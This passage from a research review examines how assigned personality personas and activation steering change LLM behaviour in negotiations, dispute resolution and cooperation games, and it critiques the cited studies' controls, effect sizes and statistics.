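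Huang and Hadfi also found that agreeable models closed more deals, but the effect was tiny for GPT-4. Their study explicitly allowed buyers to pay more for a really good item or for extras, so even a stubborn buyer had a reason to accept a deal.

### How far a persona can move the price

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, report prices from 1,737 negotiations between six models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. Prices were in an invented currency, the ZUP. An object cost the seller 40 ZUP to make and the buyer was willing to pay up to 60, so the zone of agreement was 20 ZUP wide.

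The researchers describe each persona in Big Five terms, with "cooperative" as high in agreeableness and openness and "competitive" as low in agreeableness and high in extraversion. The personas themselves were not Big Five profiles. Models in a control condition received no persona.

| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 46.38 |
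| Cunning | 55.08 | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 49.04 |
| None | 47.54 | 50.99 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 46.74 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 52.33 |

Competitive sellers got about 12 ZUP more than cooperative ones, or 60 percent of the zone of agreement. Competitive buyers paid 6 ZUP less than cooperative ones. Desperate buyers, who were prompted to beg and exaggerate their need, paid almost as little as competitive buyers, but desperate sellers got no higher price than sellers with no persona.

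The control condition makes these results more informative than those of Huang and Hadfi, who gave every model a personality. Compared with no persona, a competitive persona raised the seller's price by 8.4 ZUP, while a cooperative one lowered it by 3.7. Buyers paid 4.6 ZUP less with a competitive persona and 1.4 more with a cooperative one. So the models without a persona bargained more like cooperative negotiators than like competitive ones, which fits what developers generally want from an assistant. A correlation across the whole range from disagreeable to agreeable may therefore mostly reflect what happens at the disagreeable end.

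The choice of model mattered about as much as the persona. Averaged over all personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold at 55.05 ZUP and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 40.07, which barely covered the cost of production. Selling prices had a range of 15 ZUP between models and 12 between personas. Among buyers, both ranges were about 6 ZUP.

Models also differed in how strongly they responded to a persona. Jeon and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the price and used it to estimate how much each persona contributed. They estimated that personas moved the selling price by 13.0 ZUP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 5.1 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers take the wide range as a sign that more capable models imitate human behaviour better. But following an instruction to "push aggressively" is not obviously human behaviour, and the study had no human negotiators to compare the models with.

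### Traits that a judge notices

Cohen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues*, found that assigned personality traits affected almost every outcome except money. They had GPT-4o mini haggle over ten goods in Sotopia, a simulator in which models play characters with private goals, and collected 8,686 transcripts. In Sotopia, an evaluator model reads the transcript and rates each participant on seven scales, such as how well it achieved its goal and how believable it was, rather than scoring the negotiation by its price.

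The assigned traits reliably changed the overall score and the ratings for believability, goal achievement and gaining knowledge, but not the rating for financial and material benefits. Most of the affected ratings are weak measures of bargaining. Believability, which the traits changed most consistently, partly measures how well the model kept to its character profile.

The direction of the effects is also suspicious. Ratings tended to rise with every trait except neuroticism, and to fall with neuroticism. This could be because traits that sound good make for better negotiators, or because the evaluator model rates pleasant characters more highly. The final prices could have helped to separate these explanations. The null result for financial benefits is weak evidence that the traits left prices unchanged, because a rating from −5 to 5 may not reflect a difference of a few dollars.

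*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, includes real people as well as simulated ones. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations with GPT-4o in which a simulated person with assigned traits dealt with an AI agent, for instance as a job candidate negotiating salary and starting date. They then put 290 real people in the simulated person's place. In the simulations, the person's extraversion and agreeableness were among the strongest influences on the outcomes. With real people, the AI agent's attributes mattered more, above all whether it revealed its reasoning.

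Simulations may exaggerate the effects of personality. The same paper cites a replication of 156 psychological experiments in which models produced effects two to three times as large as people did. But the human part of this study had little chance of detecting an effect of agreeableness. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on it, including four in the hiring task where one side's gain was the other's loss. The simulations had equal numbers of agreeable and disagreeable characters.

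### Anchoring affects the models, whatever their traits

Barry and Friedman's extraverted buyers lost money mainly through the opening offers, so anchoring might have a similar effect in models. Takenami and colleagues looked for this effect using the adjective method and 161 goods. In one condition the seller received no special instruction, and in another it had to open above its target price. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

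When GPT-4o played both sides, high opening offers from the seller lowered the buyer's average utility from −.04 to −.41. If the seller's ideal price is $100 and the buyer's is $60, that corresponds to paying about $10 more. Warning the buyer about the tactic raised its utility only slightly, to −.35. In a questionnaire afterwards, the GPT-4o buyers who had paid more reported being no less satisfied, perhaps because they had "won" a large reduction from an inflated price.

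The researchers measured each buyer's susceptibility as the utility it lost when the seller used an anchor:

susceptibility = buyer's utility without the anchor − buyer's utility with the anchor

They then correlated susceptibility with the buyer's five assigned traits in six models. All 30 correlations were between −.092 and .100, and none was significant. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a correlation of .20, but would have missed one of .10 more often than not. Susceptibility is also a noisy measure, because it is the difference between two single negotiations, each affected by chance, and because a dollar or two can change the utility greatly for cheap goods. For a stool with ideal prices of $15 and $13, a price $2 higher lowers the buyer's utility by more than 1.

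Agreeable buyers could still pay more, despite this result. If an agreeable buyer pays $5 too much with or without an anchor, agreeableness costs it money but doesn't make it more susceptible to anchoring. But the experiment makes it unlikely that assigned traits affect models' prices mainly by making them easier to anchor.

The kind of model made more difference. Takenami and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost .20 of utility to the anchor, compared with .32 for GPT-4o. QwQ lost nothing, compared with .20 for Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. Without a warning, only QwQ had a clear advantage.

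### Which findings recur

The most consistent result is the lower price for the agreeable side, which appears in all three models that Huang and Hadfi tested, in GPT-4 Turbo when the players divided a sum of money, and in the pooled results of the six models that Jeon and colleagues compared. This effect largely disappears when the parties can trade across several items. Agreeable versions of Huang and Hadfi's three models and of GPT-4 Turbo also tended to close more deals, but the size of this effect varies from negligible to large enough to reverse who earns more overall. For the other four traits, no effect on price has recurred across models.

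Effect sizes are harder to compare because the studies use different units, but they seem to grow as the prompt describes bargaining more directly. In Huang and Hadfi's prompts, only three of the 15 adjectives concerned agreeableness, and the correlations were modest. Noh and Chang's disagreeable models received a longer description that included "competitive" and "hardheaded", and took about $63 of $100 from agreeable opponents. Jeon and colleagues told their competitive models how to negotiate, and the difference in sellers' prices was 60 percent of the zone of agreement. The tasks and models also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the larger effects. Describing a seller as "stingy" is also close to giving an instruction about price, and none of these experiments separates the effect of a trait from the effect of such an instruction.

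The 2024 numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They describe GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which newer models have replaced, and even among models of the same year, the response to a persona differed by a factor of two and a half. It is reasonable to expect a current model to settle for less in a pure price negotiation if it is assigned a more agreeable personality, but finding out how much less would require trials.

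## Trait or instruction: what the controls show

If a prompt tells a model that it is "very uncooperative, very selfish" and the model then refuses every offer, it may have taken on a trait or may simply be following an instruction. The two look much the same in a single negotiation. But a trait should also affect behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention and persist when the prompt is reworded, while an instruction should mainly affect the behaviour it describes. Several experiments from 2026 include controls that help to distinguish them.

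### Disagreeable teams

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested one assigned trait, agreeableness, in three kinds of work. Three models wrote a computer game together, five models developed a research idea, and a buyer and a seller haggled over a consumer product. The researchers used the adjective method, with seven adjectives for agreeableness and none for the other traits. Every model on a team got the same profile, so a disagreeable buyer always faced a disagreeable seller.

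The profile changed how the teams talked. In GPT-4o's coding teams, questions, disagreements and suggestions normally made up 44 percent of the labelled contributions, and the rest acknowledged what someone else had proposed. In disagreeable teams, the 44 percent rose to 93 percent.

Whether this affected the work depended on the task. In research, disagreeable GPT-4o teams reached 3.5 milestones instead of 10.5, and Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1 teams also did clearly worse, though Claude Sonnet 4 teams did not. In coding, only Grok-3 teams reached significantly fewer milestones. Keluskar and colleagues think rudeness does less harm in coding because a program has to satisfy formal rules however the team members treat each other. The coding results are too imprecise to establish this. For GPT-4o, they are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a drop of about one and a half standard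 deviations.

The effect on bargaining was very large. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement, based on 100 negotiations for each model and condition.

| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

Grok-3 never reached an agreement, with or without a personality prompt. Claude's agreement rate without one is 31 percent in the paper's detailed bargaining results but 40 percent in its comparison of the three kinds of work, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The agreeable prompt raised Claude's rate and the disagreeable prompt lowered it, whichever baseline is used. DeepSeek's rise from 18 to 26 percent could easily be due to chance.

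Agreement rates don't show whether the refused offers were worth accepting. Because both sides had the same profile, the rates also don't show how a disagreeable model would do against an ordinary one.

### The same trait in politer words

The last column of the table comes from a control for the tone of the adjectives. Words like "unkind" and "harsh" describe low agreeableness, but they are also insults, and a model may react to them as it would to any hostile text. Keluskar and colleagues therefore wrote a politer description, which described the model as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and as preferring efficiency to diplomacy.

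With the politer prompt, agreement still fell to between 32 and 43 percent of its usual level, but with the insulting adjectives it fell to almost nothing. The tone of the adjectives therefore explains much of the effect, but not all of it. In coding, the politer prompt produced almost no open disagreement. In research, it brought GPT-4o most of the way back to its normal performance (8.9 milestones), while Grok-3 and DeepSeek performed about as they had with the insulting adjectives.

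Keluskar and colleagues interpret what remains as a real trait effect that differs between models. The bargaining results don't support that conclusion, because the politer prompt removes the hostility but still tells the model that it is sceptical of consensus, which is close to an instruction about agreeing.

GPT-4o's language also suggests that disagreeable models can fail to reach agreements without being hostile. In the coding task, 43 percent of what disagreeable Claude teams wrote contained hostile language, and one model called a teammate an "incompetent fool". Disagreeable GPT-4o teams produced no hostile language, yet both models almost completely stopped reaching agreements when they bargained.

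A stricter control would describe a disagreeable character using only details unrelated to deals, such as being rude about other people's cooking and never remembering a birthday. If a model playing that character also conceded less, it would be hard to explain the result as the model obeying an instruction.

### An order never to accept

The disagreeable models might simply have treated their prompt as an order to refuse. To test this, Keluskar and colleagues explicitly told other models to keep making proposals but never finalise a deal. They then counted how often a model moved away from its opening offer.

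| Model | No personality | Disagreeable | Told never to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |

When GPT-4o was disagreeable, it revised its offers almost as often as usual but accepted a deal in only 1 percent of negotiations. Claude revised its offer in 36 percent of negotiations when it was disagreeable. When Claude was told never to accept a deal, it made no revisions because it ended the negotiation on its first turn.

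So the disagreeable prompt doesn't have the same effect as an order never to accept. The paper says disagreeable models exchange counteroffers at near-normal rates, which is true of GPT-4o, but DeepSeek and Grok-3 moved much less often than usual. The count also records only whether a model moved, so it treats a seller's one-dollar reduction the same as a twenty-dollar one.

The control rules out one particular instruction, but the disagreeable prompt can still be a different kind of instruction. "Be selfish and uncooperative" leaves a negotiator free to make small concessions, whereas "never accept" gives it little reason to make any. A person given these two instructions would also bargain differently under each, though neither would change their personality.

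### One prompt in four settings

Another approach is to keep the prompt fixed and change the situation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) assigned a model a high or low level of one Big Five trait and had it talk to a partner with no assigned personality. The four settings were small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. The paper doesn't name the model.

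A separate model read each conversation and rated the speaker's personality. Its ratings separated high from low trait levels most clearly in small talk and the decision about the artworks, and less clearly in the dispute and the conversation with the distressed partner. An older text classifier, which had no information about the setting, also distinguished the traits best in small talk. Someone who chooses a negotiating persona after a friendly chat may therefore find its character less obvious once the bargaining starts.

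Agreeableness still had a large effect on concessions. The model played a buyer who began by demanding a full refund, and Han, Kwon and Gratch measured the concession in each round as

concession = 100% − refund demanded

Agreeable buyers gave up more and more, passing 40 percent by the last turns. Disagreeable and highly neurotic buyers stayed below 10 percent for most of the conversation. Buyers with an assigned level of openness or extraversion ended at about 20 to 25 percent. The agreeable prompt contained the word "cooperative" and the disagreeable one contained "argumentative", so these curves have the same problem as the results from Keluskar and colleagues.

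The agreement rates in this experiment are weak evidence. Agreeable buyers settled 20 percent of disputes and disagreeable buyers settled none, but every published rate is a multiple of 10 percent, which suggests that each condition had about ten conversations and that the difference is about two settlements.

### What Whole Trait Theory can and cannot add

Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the variation between settings using Whole Trait Theory, which the psychologist William Fleeson developed from 2001 onwards. The theory starts from the fact that people's behaviour varies a great deal from hour to hour. If you rated a woman's talkativeness every evening for a month, you might give her a 6 at a wedding, a 2 after a long drive, and a 4 or 5 on most other evenings. According to the theory, her extraversion is the whole distribution of these momentary states, which has a stable average.

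In the second part of the theory, a person's goals, beliefs and feelings at the time determine which state appears. An extravert who wants to make friends becomes sociable, but may become assertive in a hard negotiation. On this account, a change in behaviour between settings is part of how a trait works.

Under the theory, a model can have a trait and still behave differently in two settings. But this variation isn't evidence for a trait, because an instruction also produces different behaviour in different settings. An actor told to play a grump, for example, will grumble more loudly in a bar than at a funeral.

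Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) show this with models in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They built three investigation games with the same four kinds of action and the same sequence of decisions, but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. In one test they ordered GPT-4o to make at least 60 percent of its actions of one kind, such as reading documents. The share of those actions still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points. The effect therefore depended on the setting even though the order was an instruction, not a personality trait.

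The variation would count as evidence for a trait only if it passed tests that variation produced by an instruction is less likely to pass. A model's average over one set of situations should predict its average over a new set, and researchers should be able to say in advance which situations will raise or lower it. Ideally this would also hold for a model with no assigned personality, since an assigned profile stays in the prompt throughout and could produce a stable average by itself. Han, Kwon and Gratch compared four settings without making such predictions, and they leave open whether the changes serve the same function as in people.

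Without advance predictions, the theory can fit almost any result. In the decision about the artworks, highly neurotic models reached agreement in 90 percent of cases and calm ones in 30 percent, whereas in the dispute the neurotic models hardly conceded. The trait's effect may change when the goal is cooperative, or the models may just respond inconsistently to the word "anxious".

### Telling a model its own scores

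Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, described personality in prompts with numbers instead of adjectives. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire 20 times and averaged the scores. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs, such as one that always defects (betrays the other player) and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In one condition, the prompt included the model's own average scores.

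All three models cooperated more when given their own scores. GPT-5 had often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, but when given its scores it cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time with opponents that cooperated or reciprocated. If the scores had described a disposition already at work, repeating them should have changed little, so they seem to have worked as an instruction. However, any mention of personality might have encouraged the models to act more like a sociable person. A prompt with average human scores would have helped separate these explanations.

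Sakai and colleagues then changed one score at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the strongest effect. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, whatever the opponent did. Under the experiment's payoffs, always defecting against tit-for-tat earns only 14 points over ten rounds (5 in the first and 1 in each of the other nine), while always cooperating earns 30 (3 a round).

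The researchers argue that the models were doing more than complying with the prompt, because they adjusted to their opponents. GPT-5, for example, remained unwilling to cooperate with a program that always defected, even when the prompt stated its own high agreeableness score. This shows that the model responded to the game, but a person told to be agreeable would also stop trusting a partner who betrayed them every time. When agreeableness was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 didn't adjust at all, which is what the researchers say simple compliance would look like.

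### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Steering adds a pattern to the numbers inside a model, so the prompt can describe only the game, without any trait words. In an early example, *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, towards agreeableness. Its median rate of cooperation with an opponent that always defected rose from 0 to .44, and its rate of retaliation against a random opponent fell from 1.00 to .25.

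In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used games closer to bargaining. They steered the small model Qwen 2.5-7B towards altruism and asked it how much of $100 it would give to another player. The average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. The model also offered more in the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the proposed split and leave both with nothing.

Steering away from altruism didn't reliably make the model selfish, and strong steering even increased its offers. When steered towards forgiveness, the model gave answers that another model rated as more forgiving, but it sent smaller amounts in a game with a partner who had betrayed it. It described these amounts as careful steps towards rebuilding trust, so its text alone would have given the wrong idea of how it played.

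These experiments show that small models have internal patterns that affect generosity even when the prompt contains no trait words. But they don't fully rule out the effect of instructions, because the patterns came from prompts. To find the altruism pattern, Sun and Zhang asked the model to answer moral dilemmas altruistically and non-altruistically, and took the difference between its internal states. Adding that difference later may have the same effect as telling the model to be altruistic.

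Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, started from behaviour instead. For each trait, they collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, then searched an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for single internal features that were active more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. When the researchers reworded the reactions, the selected features still separated them, so the features did not depend only on particular words.

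The researchers then strengthened or weakened these features while the model gave advice about everyday situations and chose between several options. The table compares how often the model chose an option that reflected a high level of the trait with these changes and with a persona prompt.

| Trait | Unchanged model | Feature strengthened / weakened | High / low persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
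| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 61% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 57% / 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 22% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 62% / 40% |

This is the best evidence so far for something trait-like inside a model, because one feature affected choices in many different situations. But the size of the effect varied greatly between traits and was negligible for openness. Giving advice is also different from acting with something at stake, and Zhang and colleagues did not test bargaining. In the risk-taking experiments by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, patterns taken from personality descriptions changed the models' self-descriptions but not their choices.

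In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered a model in price negotiations, though towards polite and effective bargaining rather than a Big Five trait. Compared with a prompt that asked for such behaviour, steering Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of replies with indirect requests from 24 to 37 percent and lowered the share with direct language from 30 to 19 percent. The price barely changed, with the average improvement rising from 0.40 to 0.52 percent, a difference of 12 cents on a $100 item.

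### Why bargaining changes and sycophancy hardly does

The same kind of prompt that almost eliminated agreements in bargaining barely changed how often models gave in to a user's opinion about a moral dilemma. The most likely reason is that the prompt's words match the available actions in bargaining but not in the dilemma task. A negotiator has to accept or refuse, and "uncooperative" and "selfish" both suggest refusing. "Agreeable" doesn't clearly favour either answer to a dilemma.

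Wang and colleagues tested this idea directly in their investigation games. They used ten personas with three models from Meta and OpenAI, and found that the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. A program trained to recognise the personas from their behaviour in one story was right 10.4 percent of the time in another, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

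The personas that did carry over tended to be clearly linked to an action. One preferred learning through "conversation and discussion", and talking to characters was one of the four things a player could do. The researchers rewrote this persona to value "dialogic sense-making" and similar abstractions, keeping roughly the same meaning. Its consistency between stories, measured as an average correlation, fell from .22 to .01. Another persona's consistency fell from .86 to .37 when it lost its concrete words.

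The second result is more convincing, because .22 was already low enough to arise by chance. The abstract version of the first persona was also so obscure that the model may have been unable to apply it. Concrete words aren't the whole explanation, since a persona that skims and moves on quickly was among the most consistent even though its description named none of the four actions. Still, both rewrites had the predicted effect.

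*LUDOBENCH* (2026) provides some independent support from the board game Ludo. It reports that most personas had weak effects on how models played. The "greedy" persona worked best, probably because it came with a concrete goal, to advance towards home. Telling a Claude Haiku model to play safely made it more aggressive. It captured a piece instead of making a safe move 88 percent of the time, up from 66 percent.

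Another possible explanation is that developers have already trained chat models to be agreeable, so a prompt asking for more agreeableness can change little. This may partly explain the sycophancy result, where the prompt pushed the trait upwards. But in negotiations, the agreeable prompt nearly doubled agreement for GPT-4o and raised it substantially for Claude, so both models still had plenty of room to become more accommodating.

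Researchers could decide between the two explanations by repeating the sycophancy test with a persona that "defers to other people's opinions" and the bargaining test with one that is merely "warm and sympathetic". If the effect depends on how closely the persona's wording matches the behavior being tested, the model should change its answers much more often with the first persona but concede only a little more than usual with the second. If it conceded as readily with the second persona as with one described as "cooperative", the case for a broad disposition would be much stronger.

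For now, the effect that experimenters attribute to agreeableness in a model's bargaining comes mostly from telling the model whether to cooperate. Someone who wants a model to hold out for a good price would therefore do better to tell it how to make concessions than to give it a tough personality.

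## Trait effects in human and model disputes compared

If assigning agreeableness to a model works mainly as an instruction to cooperate, models should differ from people in situations where agreeable people don't cooperate. Testing this requires people and models with a similar mix of personalities in the same dispute. Kwon and colleagues made this comparison using a collection of human disputes about a basketball jersey.

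### The jersey dispute

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) describe collecting these disputes from 4,061 paid online participants. The buyer reads that they ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong one. The seller reads that the buyer ordered a generic jersey and is complaining about it. Each also learns that the other has posted a damaging review. Because their accounts differ, both can sincerely believe they are right.

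Before the chat begins, participants divide 100 points among four issues: the refund, each side's review, and receiving an apology. They earn $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 based on how many of their points they obtain. After eight messages they can make a formal offer or walk away. If they walk away, the bonus is 70 cents. According to *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), the task takes about twenty minutes, including the questionnaires.

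Although the stakes were small, about 18 percent of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5 percent of the campsite negotiations in CaSiNo. In the failed disputes, sellers tended to answer the buyer's anger with their own, and the buyer then became angrier. Sellers mostly hadn't done this in the disputes that ended in agreement. If the result depends so much on how two people react to each other, either person's traits may explain little of it.

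Kwon and colleagues used the 248 disputes between two people in which both had complete Big Five scores. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* also used 248 KODIS disputes with complete scores, so it doesn't add a second group of people.

### The simulated disputes

Kwon and colleagues had two copies of the same model act out the same dispute, 500 times with GPT-4o mini, 250 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 250 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each copy received a Big Five profile in the adjective format that Huang and Hadfi had used. But Kwon and colleagues drew the trait levels from the distribution of the human scores, so extremely disagreeable models were about as rare as extremely disagreeable people. This removes one reason why earlier simulations may have exaggerated the effects of traits.

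People and simulated buyers are matched only as groups, not individually. People's questionnaire scores also contain measurement error, while a model's assigned trait level is known exactly, so the measured effects would be somewhat smaller in people even if traits worked identically in both.

Unlike the people, the models also had a prompt that required them to negotiate over at least three issues, offer some compromise whenever they rejected an offer, and change strategy if the partner flatly refused something. These rules could hide a trait's effect, for example by making a disagreeable model concede, or could give agreeable models more chances to concede.

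For each outcome, Kwon and colleagues fitted a regression with the traits of both parties:

outcome = constant + sum of (*bⱼ* × own trait *j*) + sum of (*cⱼ* × partner's trait *j*) + *d* × role

Each sum covers the five traits, so every regression has ten trait coefficients. The role term allows for differences between buyers and sellers. The regressions for accepting an offer and for walking away are logistic, so their coefficients describe changes in the log odds.

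### Scores and acceptance

Scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the effects of a party's own traits. An asterisk marks *p* < .05.

| Effect | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness on score | 0.69 | −4.38* | −2.50* | −4.48* |
| Extraversion on score | −2.18 | 1.67* | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness on score | 2.02 | −0.31 | 0.28 | 1.72* |
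| Neuroticism on score | −0.14 | −1.02 | −0.01 | −1.10 |
| Openness on score | −1.04 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 1.94* |
| Neuroticism on accepting | −0.26* | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Extraversion on accepting | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.17* | 0.12 |

No trait reliably predicted people's scores, but agreeableness lowered the scores of all three models. If each of the six assigned levels of agreeableness counts as one unit, GPT-4o mini would score about 22 points lower at the highest level than at the lowest. The role made a bigger difference, with GPT-4o mini's sellers scoring about 34 points more than its buyers and Claude's buyers about 24 points more than its sellers. Among people, buyers scored about 6 points more than sellers.

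If agreeable models lost points by giving them away, their partners' scores should have risen. Claude's score did rise, by 3.05 for each unit of its partner's agreeableness. The corresponding gains for GPT-4o mini and Gemini were only 0.81 and 0.58, and neither differs reliably from zero. So in those two models, much of what the agreeable side lost did not go to its partner.

Neuroticism reliably predicted acceptance only in people. With a coefficient of −0.26, the odds that a person was the one to accept fell by about 23 percent for each additional unit of neuroticism.

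Kwon and colleagues also analysed buyers and sellers separately, but some of their figures are inconsistent. They report that agreeableness changed GPT-4o mini's score by −2.62 for buyers and −3.32 for sellers, but they estimate the difference between the roles at −3.40, which would make the effect for sellers −6.02. The −6.02 figure is more plausible because it averages with −2.62 to about −4.3, close to the overall effect of −4.38. If it is correct, agreeableness lowered sellers' scores by more than twice as much as buyers'.

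In the separate analysis, people and GPT-4o mini appear similar in one respect. Agreeable buyers were less likely to accept among both people (−0.39, *p* = .049) and GPT-4o mini agents (−0.14, *p* = .043), though both results only just reach significance.

### Competitive moves, reciprocity and escalation

The coefficients in the next table are in percentage points. For example, each unit of agreeableness lowered Claude's escalation rate by 2.45 points.

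| Effect of own trait | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion on share of competitive moves | 1.74* | 0.95* | −0.18 | 1.07* |
| Neuroticism on share of competitive moves | 1.11 | 0.88* | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Openness on cooperative reciprocity | 4.03* | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| Agreeableness on cooperative reciprocity | −0.74 | 1.10* | 1.04* | 1.51* |
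| Agreeableness on competitive reciprocity | −3.12 | −1.47* | −3.39* | 1.31 |
| Agreeableness on escalation | −0.73 | −1.37* | −2.45* | 0.92 |
| Agreeableness on de-escalation | −0.35 | 1.83* | 0.00 | 1.91 |

Agreeable models reciprocated cooperation more often, and agreeable copies of GPT-4o mini and Claude escalated less. Agreeableness had no reliable effect on any of these measures in people. People reciprocated cooperation more if they were high in openness, and less if their partner was high in conscientiousness (−4.98).

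People and models match best on extraversion's effect on competitive moves. The effect has the same direction in people, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but does not appear in Claude. If extraversion had no effect in any of the three models, the chance that at least two would show a significant effect in the same direction as people would be about 1 in 500. Kwon and colleagues looked at many other effects, so this figure overstates the evidence, but luck is still not a very good explanation.

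The table uses the complete regression results from the paper's appendix. For Claude, these differ from the paper's summary table, which lists only two trait effects on tactics, both on escalation. The appendix also lists significant effects of agreeableness on Claude's cooperative moves, competitive moves and both kinds of reciprocity. These results contradict Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that Claude resembles people in several of these respects because neither shows an effect.

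Kwon and colleagues also give the effect of agreeableness on GPT-4o mini's de-escalation as −1.83 in their discussion but +1.83 in both tables. The positive figure is almost certainly right, because agreeable copies of GPT-4o mini showed less competitive reciprocity, which is nearly the opposite of de-escalation.

### One finding counted twice

The regressions for acceptance are odd in that every trait's effects on the party who has it and on the partner are about equal in size and opposite in sign. In people, a person's own neuroticism has a coefficient of −0.26 and the partner's has 0.27. In Claude, the coefficients for extraversion are −0.17 and 0.17. The constants are also zero, or within rounding of it.

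This happens if the analysis includes only disputes in which exactly one party accepted, and gives each party a separate row. If Ana accepts Ben's offer, her row records an acceptance, with her traits as "own" and Ben's as "partner", while Ben's row records no acceptance, with the labels reversed. Because only one of them can accept, anything that makes Ana more likely to be the one who does makes Ben less likely by the same amount.

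The acceptance measure therefore shows which party accepted the other's offer, not whether neurotic people reach fewer agreements. Kwon and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as separate findings, that neurotic people hesitate to commit and that their partners try to appease them. Either behavior alone would produce both coefficients, so the regression is not evidence for one over the other.

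Kwon and colleagues also report that GPT-4o mini and Gemini were more likely to walk away when the two negotiators' personalities were very different. But the coefficients show only that when a negotiator walked away, it was more often the more open copy of GPT-4o mini or the more neurotic copy of Gemini. To test whether personality differences make walkouts more likely, researchers would have to compare disputes that ended in a walkout with those that did not.

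The overall share of competitive moves has a similar problem. A party's own traits and the partner's traits have almost the same effects on it, such as 1.74 and 1.80 for extraversion in people. Role also has almost no effect, although human sellers appealed to rules and rights far more often than buyers did. The researchers probably calculated this share for the whole conversation instead of for each speaker. If so, disputes involving extraverts contained more competitive moves, but the extraverts did not necessarily make them.

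### How many effects chance would produce

The analysis has ten trait coefficients for each of nine main outcomes in each of four groups. Claude has no results for walking away, which leaves 350 coefficients. If no trait had any effect, about 17 or 18 of them would still have *p*-values below .05, but the complete tables have 52 that do.

| Group | Trait coefficients | Expected by chance | Significant |
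|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 4.5 | 11 |

Assigned traits clearly affected the models, but the human results are close to what chance would produce. With 90 independent tests and no real effects, seven or more would be significant about one time in six. After merging the coefficients that repeat each other, about five distinct findings remain out of 70, and chance would produce 3.5 on average. The smallest of the 90 human *p*-values is .008, compared with an average of about .011 by chance alone.

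The effects of agreeableness on the models' scores are much stronger. All three would remain significant even after a strict correction for 350 tests.

Kwon and colleagues call neuroticism the strongest predictor of strategic outcomes in people. Among the nine main outcomes, only the result for acceptance supports this. They also ran regressions for finer types of move, in which people made fewer proposals and more concessions to neurotic partners. The concessions fit the idea that people appease neurotic partners. But with these regressions included, there are 290 human coefficients, of which 21 are significant, and about 14 or 15 would be expected to be significant by chance. These disputes therefore don't establish the appeasement idea, though it is worth testing on new ones.

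### What 248 disputes could detect

The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about .18 if each of the 248 disputes counts as one observation, or about .13 if the two people in each dispute count as independent. Both figures are slightly too low because some data are missing.

The study could therefore have detected a correlation near .20, about the largest usually found for broad traits. It had only a 15 to 27 percent chance of detecting one as small as the −.06 that Barry and Friedman found between agreeableness and gain. Detecting a correlation that small reliably would take about 2,200 people, roughly half of all KODIS participants.

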